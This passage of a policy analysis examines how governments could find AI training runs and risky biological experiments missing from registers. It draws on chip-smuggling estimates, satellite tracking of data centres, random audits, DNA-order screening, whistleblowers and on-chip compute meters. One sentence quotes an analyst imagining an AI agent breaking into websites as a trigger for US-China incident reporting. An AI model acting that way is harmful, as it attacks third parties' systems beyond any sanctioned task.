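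Companies own most of the world's AI supercomputers and have outpaced governments and universities, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). This suggests state projects are a small part of the total for now, though any such survey is likely to miss secret machines.

The usual reason for these exemptions is that an entry giving the size of a military cluster would help an adversary. That risk justifies keeping the entry secret but is a weak reason to omit it, because a legislative committee with security clearance could read a classified register. In biology, the Select Agent Program does cover government laboratories, and in 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory halt its work with select agents over safety failings. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are also supposed to declare their biological defence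 work to each other, but no treaty provides for similar declarations of military computing.

### Chips that should not be there

The best evidence on concealed computing concerns chips that reached China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 *H100-equivalents* had done so by the end of 2025, a unit that expresses the speed of different chips as a number of H100s. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's.

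Epoch AI, a research group, reached it from two directions:

- **Diversion.** Researchers added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total for claims that might be false or overstated, then raised it for cases that nobody had discovered. The result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
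- **Resale.** They multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed dealers. This gave about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The diversion figure depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators find. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to smuggling.

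Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from the same work. The CNAS work relied on thin data. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the report calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

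Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs offices also differ in how they value and classify goods that pass through a third country.

The lower bound from prosecutions depends on the standard of proof. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. If the mix of chips was the same throughout, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 141,000. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least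 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists have reported the difference, but no court has found that the missing chips went to China. The one entry that Epoch AI supports with a plea deal accounts for fewer than 2,000.

Public records show even less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and institutes buying 56 restricted chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The value of the shipments is tiny compared with the billions of dollars in the Supermicro case.

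Even if the estimate of 660,000 chips is right, many of them are probably scattered among companies that could not carry out a frontier training run. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. The total therefore does not mean that China has six hidden clusters of 100,000 chips. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Is a frontier training run too large to hide?

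*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US regulator that would approve frontier models before training. It says a company would find it "quite difficult" to do large-scale training without detection, and classes the problem as "shallow", meaning that regulators can readily solve it. It argues that few data centres could do the work, and that those already had to report their location and computing capacity to the federal government. Cloud providers could check who their customers were, and auditors could visit the large sites, especially the reported ones. The enormous cost would also deter cheating.

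That reporting duty lapsed in January 2025, and no final rule on cloud customers appears to have followed. Auditors could still visit data centres if a new law allowed it, but they would have to compile their own list of sites. Only two of the original reasons for the proposal remain, the cost and the physical size of the sites. Even while the duty was in force, it was too weak to support the argument, because a cluster half the reportable size could finish a 10^26-operation run in two months.

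Large AI data centres are still hard to hide because their cooling equipment is difficult to disguise, and outsiders can find them without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database of such sites, built from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Its first 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the world's supply at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. A company that put 100,000 chips in one building would very likely be noticed.

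Locating a computing site does not show what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Electricity use does not identify the work either, because climate simulations and financial modelling also need a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

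Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), a database entry for one site in Nebraska, estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. It names Google as the owner of the chips, but marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Users are even harder to identify at rented sites. According to Epoch AI's website, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it".

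The argument is also weaker outside the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 verified sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more than volunteers using commercial images can, but they rarely publish it.

A register can rely on training sites being hard to hide only while dangerous models need large ones. In the earlier example, even the slower rate of algorithmic progress cut the number of H100s needed from 10,000 to about 1,000 in two years, which puts the run well below 10 megawatts. Spreading training over many smaller sites also weakens any register that relies on cluster size. The claim that training is too large to hide is therefore broadly right about the buildings used for the largest current runs, but it gives little reason to think that anyone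 would notice the training of a model that matches the frontier of two years earlier.

*Certified Safe* expressed much less confidence about what companies do after training. It classed the secret internal use of an unapproved model as a "deep" problem and suggested protecting employees who report it.

### Judging another state's declaration

A government that misses a training run at home can still demand documents, fine the company or listen to its staff, but it has none of these powers over another state. Under an international agreement to limit AI training, each party would probably begin by declaring its chips and data centres, and the others would have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

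An agreement would depend mostly on its opening declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make advanced ones, but the existing stock is harder to account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner and only about 15 per cent to a particular facility. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that Epoch AI could name, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

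Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China had joined an agreement then and declared 1.5 million, the declaration could have been accurate, or it could have omitted up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen clusters that could each complete a 10^26 run in about a month. An American official could not have told which from these estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible figure of its own.

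A government could make a false declaration by mistake. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls, but officials in Beijing may have no full count of what dealers have imported. An accurate declaration would also show Washington how well its export controls were working. The United States would struggle to make a complete declaration too, because no federal register covers the company in Texas with 50,000 chips of its own. Both governments would be reluctant to include military sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections for undeclared clusters and checks that data centres contain no hidden rooms. These measures would require states to admit foreign inspectors.

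The United States and China have so far agreed to something much more modest. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council used nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command.

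When President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted the next day that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips and that the White House had not yet issued its own. None of these public statements mentions exchanging information about data centres, chip stocks or planned training runs.

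The timing was poor for such an exchange because the US rule against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting. A Chinese declaration of rented computing in Southeast Asia would have given American officials a list of sites to investigate.

Warning each other about incidents is easier, because neither side has to reveal its total capacity. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consultancy, says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. The United States has no general federal requirement that AI companies report serious incidents.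 California and New York require incident reports, but these go to state offices that have no part in the channel to Beijing.

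## How can missing entries be estimated and found?

A declaration is *incorrect* if something in it is false, and *incomplete* if it leaves something out. An official can check that an entry is correct by visiting the address and comparing what is there with the paperwork. To check that a register is complete, the official has to look for work at addresses nobody has supplied. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem longer than anyone else.

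### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. For about two decades it relied mainly on *material accountancy*, in which inspectors measured the material at facilities a government had declared and checked once a year that the accounts balanced. Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's later reforms, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that this method was reliable for declared material, but it could do little to show whether a government had declared everything.

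In 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had agreed to IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The agency already had legal authority to look beyond declared sites. The governments that drafted the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material a state reported, but in practice inspectors had mostly checked only that material. According to an IAEA account of the Iraqi inspections, the press had speculated for years about hidden work. National governments held what little information there was, and passed edited versions to the inspectors only in 1991.

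The agency's governors responded in May 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can accept on top of its existing one. It gives inspectors information about, and access to, much more than the declared stock of material:

- the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste
- every building on a nuclear site, at short notice
- research related to the fuel cycle
- the manufacture, import and export of sensitive equipment
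- environmental samples from places the state has not declared

Analysts compare the state's declaration with satellite images, scientific papers, trade journals and tips from other governments. They check, for example, whether the state's imports of specialised equipment fit the programme it has declared. If the imports don't fit, the agency asks for an explanation.

The IAEA used these powers in 2019 and 2020 to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, and found man-made uranium particles at each. But even with these powers, the agency often can't say that a declaration is complete. In 2024, both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol were in force for 137 states. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

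Finding missing entries depends a lot on cooperation. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency examined whether the first declarations of South Africa and North Korea were complete, partly by comparing the operating histories of their facilities with the material they declared. South Africa helped throughout, and the agency eventually reached a conclusion. North Korea stopped helping when inconsistencies appeared, and a decade later the agency still couldn't reach one.

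An authority that oversees biology or computing could make the same comparison with outside records. The sampling would be harder to adapt to computing, because a training run leaves files and logs that the owner can delete, whereas uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards.

### Auditing the people who answer "no"

Among the registers for biology and computing, the new US biological policy comes closest to having a built-in check for missing entries. Under the text ASPR published, the independent review panel may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations (signed "no" answers) each year.

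Suppose investigators sign 1,000 negative attestations in a year and 4 of them are false. A full audit draws 250. The chance that it draws none of the false ones is:

(750 ÷ 1,000) × (749 ÷ 999) × (748 ÷ 998) × (747 ÷ 997) ≈ 0.32

The audit therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the four false statements. It has a 75 per cent chance of missing any particular one, and on average it draws only one.

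Auditors also have to recognise a false statement when they draw it. If they do so half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 41 per cent. That recognition rate may be too high, since auditors work from the same vague definition that the investigator misread. The policy also sets 25 per cent as the maximum share audited, with no minimum. An audit of 2 per cent would have only an 8 per cent chance of drawing any of the four.

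Random audits can also be used to estimate how many statements are false. If auditors check 250 of 1,000 statements and find no false ones, the full 1,000 probably contain no more than about ten, because a sample of that size would miss all ten only 6 per cent of the time. If they find one, the best estimate is four, but anything from one to 19 is plausible. These ranges are wide, and they assume that auditors recognise every false statement they check. Tips and complaints cannot provide even a rough estimate, because people complain about work that already looks suspicious.

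The policy's wording could undermine the audit. Funding agencies must send the panel all positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF research" and on risky foreign proposals that they are considering for funding. Read narrowly, this excludes routine negative attestations that nobody has questioned, which a random audit needs. A broader reading fits the audit power better, but the agencies would have to settle the question in their guidance.

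On any reading, the panel can draw only from submitted proposals. A company that pays for its own experiments and takes no federal money signs nothing, so it cannot be selected, however large the sample.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Officials can estimate the total number of sites from two lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Officials can similarly check what share of the sites on one list also appear on the other.

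Suppose a register contains 40 sites. Researchers compile their own list of 30 without looking at the register, and 20 sites turn out to be on both. The register therefore includes two thirds of the researchers' sites. If it also includes two thirds of all sites, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different sites, so the estimate implies that ten more are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 50 to 70.

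The calculation assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is rarely true here. A very large data centre needs permits, attracts reporters and has a legal department that files its forms, so it tends to appear everywhere. A small one may appear nowhere. The following invented figures have the same totals as the first example:

| Sites | True number | On the register | On the researchers' list | On both |
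|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Small | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 75 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The simple estimate is still 60, but there are 75 sites. An official who knows which sites are large can correct the estimate by calculating each group separately, which gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25 large sites and 20 × 10 ÷ 4 = 50 small ones.

The correction does not account for sites whose owners hide them from everybody. If there were another 15 of those, the true total would be 90, but the official's figures would be the same. It is therefore safer to treat a two-list estimate as a minimum.

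Careless matching causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the register lists a site under a shell company and the researchers list it under the parent company, an analyst may count one site as two. Missing 4 of the 20 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 60 to 75. Comparing addresses or map coordinates avoids most of these mistakes.

The two lists should also come from different kinds of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two data-centre trackers, Epoch AI's public database and a model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies. Both use satellite images, so both may miss sites that are hard to recognise from above, and an overlap between them would make each look more complete than it is. Lists based on electricity meters and chip deliveries would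 make a better pair, because disguising a building's roof would not hide it from either.

### Counting AI computers from outside

Outsiders have made more progress on counting AI computers than on counting risky experiments. Epoch AI has public datasets on data centres, clusters and chip sales, each built from different evidence.

Epoch AI's data centre database is now the most useful one for checking a register. According to its *Methodology*, the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. It covered about 15 per cent at its launch. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

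The researchers usually start from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, then look for the building. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of one county there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in another business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

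They then estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost the same figure. They subtract the cooling needed for other equipment to get the power available to the computers, then divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

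Epoch AI thinks that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some early mistakes were much bigger. For example, it put one Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

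The 46 per cent is a share of computing capacity, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular site is in the database. The researchers mostly look for the biggest sites, and they acknowledge that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing capacity. One of the few Chinese entries, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s.

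Researchers built an older dataset of more than 500 clusters by searching the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", using a language model to extract the names of possible clusters from the articles, and looking up each one by hand. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* puts the dataset's coverage at 10 to 20 per cent of computing power in early 2025. The dataset included 20 to 37 per cent of Nvidia's H100s but only 12 per cent of the older A100s.

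*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind that dataset, found that 75 per cent of the listed computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Those shares may partly reflect which owners publicise their machines. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* leaves out the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, so an official could not match them to a register.

The third dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, estimates how many AI chips exist. It covers designers that Epoch AI believes account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. For Nvidia, the researchers divide the company's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price. They could later check their estimates against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, who said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer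 Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales gives estimates of 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

That is a good result for an estimate from public accounts, but the gap for Blackwell is 460,000 chips, roughly enough to fill the largest site in the data centre database. An authority could subtract the chips it has located from the chips sold, much as nuclear inspectors balance their accounts, to estimate how much computing it has yet to find. But it could not use the remainder to prove that one hidden cluster exists. A national balance would have a further problem, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

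### Paper trails in biology

No comparable public dataset exists for risky biological research. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The government had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025. An official who wanted an independent list would have to assemble one from several sources.

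The most promising source is the order records of companies that make physical DNA from genetic sequences sent in by scientists. In *DNA-synthesis screening*, the company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The team that recreated horsepox bought its DNA from a commercial supplier, so an order record existed well before the sponsor announced the project.

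Screening of gene synthesis orders is still largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen, and the group says they account for about 80 per cent of the market. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed that deadline, and it is unclear whether it has issued a replacement since. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

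Screening can also fail. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each supplier knows only about its own orders, so a customer can divide a suspicious sequence among several. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. To find missing projects, an authority would need to combine the suppliers' records.

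Other records are easier to obtain but less complete:

- **Biosafety committee minutes.** NIH has required institutions under its rules on engineered DNA to post these online since June 2025. If an institution receives NIH money for any such research, the rules cover all of it, so the minutes may mention an experiment that a company is paying for. A company without NIH money need not post anything.
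- **Publications.** A paper usually names its authors, methods and sponsors, and an official could compare it with the authors' attestations. If a journal asks about risky research in cover letters, the 2026 policy requires authors to say whether their institution's committee reviewed it. But papers come out after the experiment, and companies often don't publish.
- **Equipment sales.** Freezers, incubators and safety cabinets are so common in hospitals and ordinary laboratories that a list of buyers would identify few risky projects. Officials could use sales records to check an address they already suspect.

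A search of all these sources would still favour universities, because they publish papers and hold committee meetings. A famous university laboratory would probably be on every list while a small private one might be on none, so two-list estimates for biology would have the same bias as those for data centres.

### People on the inside

An employee may know about a project that has left no public record. Whether they can safely report it depends on what the law protects, which is a problem when the project has broken no rule.

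California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection applies to staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports lawbreaking. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission has a channel for anonymous reports.

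Whistleblower laws work best when a developer has hidden something it had to report. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco knows that her company is training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for internal use. California does not require notice of the run, so the company can legally keep it private. If she reports it, the law protects her only if she can point to a danger, and the size of a run is weak evidence of danger.

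Insiders in federally funded biology may have a financial reason to report violations. Under the 2026 policy, agencies are to state in every life sciences award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false could have a strong case, but one at a company without federal funding would have no false claim to sue over.

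In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside an AI developer, and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither pledge creates a legal duty, and it is unclear what the evaluators may tell a government.

How useful evaluators are for finding missing runs will depend on what the company lets them see. An evaluator who receives one finished model can check the company's claims about it, while one who can read the job schedules for all the company's clusters could also notice a model the company had never mentioned. Even then, the arrangement would cover only companies that volunteered, and a newcomer with 1,000 rented chips is unlikely to be one of them.

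### What chips could report

A chip could in principle keep its own record of its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could attest to how much computation a training run used, which chips were connected for it and where they were. These reports might also cover the training techniques and data, without revealing the data itself.

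In one design, a small extra processor sits in a sealed enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It counts the operations and produces a report that outsiders can verify. Adding up the reports from a cluster would give a total to compare with the developer's own figure. Encrypted links between the chips could show which ones worked together, so that a developer could not present reports from half the cluster as covering the whole run.

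These meters do not yet exist in a form regulators could rely on. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering as needing further research and development. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop a proper meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have meters some time between mid-2032 and 2035.

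O'Gara and colleagues list several open problems. Owners, possibly including governments, could tamper with the hardware, and the reports might reveal trade secrets. Ansari argues that a meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard in nuclear inspection.

Cloud providers can do a rougher version of this now, using billing records and measurements of how hard the chips are working. In tests, programs trained on such data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even when customers are honest, the programs would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training and a program misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind of job, it flags 19 of the 20 and 49 other jobs.

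Chip meters would mainly make declarations more accurate. A meter can show that a run declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP actually used 3 × 10^25, but millions of chips already in use don't have one. To show that a developer had declared all its runs, an authority would also need a complete list of the developer's chips.

### Which method closes which gap

In the earlier invented example, the register held 54 of 100 projects. Of the 46 missing, 25 were outside the rule, 15 were not recognised and 6 were knowingly left unreported. The table ranks the methods by how many of the 46 each could reveal at most.

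| Rank | Method | Missing projects within its reach | Main weakness | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent records | All 46 | Misses small or hidden work, and often the user | Well developed for large data centres, patchy for biology |
| 2 | Random audit | The 15 unrecognised and 6 unreported, if someone signed a "no" for them | Cannot draw work that nobody submitted | Permitted under the US biological policy |
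| 3 | Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators | Mainly the 6 unreported | Depends on legal protection, or on the company's consent | Laws in force in some places; evaluators pledged |
| 4 | Chip-based reporting | None; it checks the 54 entries | Existing chips have no secure meter | Needs research and development |

Two-list estimation is the only method in the table that estimates the total of 100, which an official could use to judge how much of the search for missing projects remains. It is not in the ranking because it doesn't identify any project.

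The order would change with the kind of project. Embedded evaluators could be the best way to learn about an internal model at a large AI company, since satellite images would show only a building everyone already knew about. For an altered virus at a company with no federal funding, DNA orders are probably the best place to look. DNA orders would not have led anyone to the laboratory in Reedley, which had bought its pathogens ready-made, but a tip from someone who worked there might have.

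## What does a register cost, and whom can it harm?

Each of these methods would give officials more information but create more work for others. Scientists and companies object to the extra work, but some of their other complaints are more serious. A list of dangerous projects can leak, and a badly designed duty to report can lead people to withhold information.

### Hours of paperwork

For AI, the Commerce Department estimated in its 2024 proposal that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on its survey, according to the Federal Register. It expected at most 15 companies to qualify. Divided among 15, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year. A single 10^26-operation run costs around $70 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so the paperwork would add about a tenth of 1 per cent to the cost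 of one run.

Companies might have spent longer on the paperwork than Commerce expected, because the proposal let officials ask about topics beyond those it listed. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the paperwork would cost only about 1 per cent as much as the run.

The burden is much heavier in biology because the duty covers so many harmless projects. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes enhanced review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research. According to Mondaq, institutions have to evaluate ongoing projects as well as proposals. If a university has 1,500 such projects and spends two hours on each, the work would take 3,000 hours, or 60 per cent of Commerce's estimate for the entire AI industry. Nearly all of that time would go to reviewing ordinary research.

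Biosafety staff had similar worries about the 2024 policy that this one replaced. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyses a two-day workshop held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants complained that the government was adding duties without adding money. One did not know whether to review about 200 existing projects. Another had asked the White House science office for the guidance it had promised on a related policy about synthetic DNA. The office replied that there would be none, and asked to hear what the institution decided.

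The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the participants' views may not be typical, and the policy they criticised never took full effect. But most participants supported the policy's aims, so their complaints are harder to dismiss as hostility to oversight.

Some evidence suggests that the older, statutory register made research less productive. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its select agent rules in 2002. Afterwards, scientists published only a fifth to a half as many papers per million dollars of federal funding. The rules probably explain only part of this drop, because funding rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001 and some of the new money went to equipment, buildings and newcomers to the field.

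Regulators can reduce the burden by asking for less from people whose work is plainly harmless, for instance a one-line "no" from a laboratory that uses no microorganisms. Sastry and colleagues recommend something similar for computing, with small-scale projects and ordinary chips excluded. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A register limited to large numbers of those chips would affect almost no computer users.

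### A list that thieves would want

A complete register of frontier AI projects would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The US Commerce Department planned to ask companies who held their model weights and how they protected the weights. It called the answers "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

Governments can fail to protect such information. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security plans from high-risk chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that they might have had access to the plans. The system still held the files even though the law under which the agency collected them had expired six months before the break-in.

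Sastry and colleagues suggest that officials request only the information they need, use secure channels and limit who can see the answers. With better technology, a regulator might learn only whether a computation followed the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar *information barriers*, which help confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. These safeguards would work better for checking a known site or run than for finding those missing from the register, which requires names and addresses to compare with other records.

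Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials are doing their job. GAO found that health agencies had shared information about risk reviews with other federal officials but had not published it. In December 2024, for example, they sent the president's homeland security adviser one of their regular reports on dual-use projects. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

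That is a poor reason for secrecy, and officials elsewhere in the department disagreed with it. Staff at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported publishing general information, such as the total numbers of proposals reviewed and refused because of risk. CDC staff added that officials should consider security risks and private or proprietary information.

GAO recommended regular publication, with allowance for security. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that all dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended, and that it would ensure public transparency once a new policy was in place. The policy came out in July 2026, so HHS can no longer cite the lack of a policy as a reason to wait.

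Officials can choose among several arrangements between full publication and full secrecy.

| What officials release | What the public can check | What a thief or rival might gain | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | Whether a known project is on the list | Addresses, plans and methods | Large data centres that outsiders have already mapped |
| Aggregate counts | Totals, trends and the share refused | Little, unless very few people file | Biology, with hundreds of projects |
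| Entries after a delay | Whether officials acted on what they knew | Old plans | Commercial training runs |
| Full entries to auditors or a legislative committee, totals to everyone else | Totals, plus the auditors' conclusions | Little, unless someone with access leaks | Military projects and dangerous methods |

Aggregate counts protect a large group better than a small one. If Commerce had announced that companies were planning two runs above 10^26 operations, a company planning one of them would have known that a rival was planning the other. A count of 250 biology projects would not reveal who was running any of them.

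Delaying publication is more useful for computing than for dual-use research. The size of a training run matters less to competitors once the model has been on sale for a year, so publishing it then could satisfy the public without doing the developer much harm. But officials should never publish instructions for making a virus more transmissible, because they may be just as dangerous ten years later.

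Publishing names can also expose people to risk, which publishing a count of projects does not. NIH now posts the membership of every active biosafety committee registered with it. This helps outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it also identifies the people who make decisions about research that some people believe could start a pandemic.

### Does oversight drive research elsewhere?

Participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues studied worried that strict rules would push risky research overseas or into places with less oversight. This is a prediction, and there appears to be no documented case of a scientist moving a dual-use project abroad to avoid a US review. The horsepox team worked in Canada with private money, but nothing suggests it went there to escape American rules.

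The select agent rules offer a partial test of whether a demanding statutory register drives scientists out of a field. Dias and colleagues found that the numbers of papers and authors on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, although more authors left the field than before. American groups also dropped some foreign partners while working more closely with others. Generous funding during this period gave scientists a strong reason to stay despite the rules.

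Restrictions on funding have a clearer effect. In 2001 President Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge in England that year amid uncertainty over the funding, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion to support the field. The July 2026 policy combines a funding ban with reporting duties. The ban seems more likely to move research, because a scientist who loses a grant has to find another sponsor, while one who has to report only needs to fill in a form.

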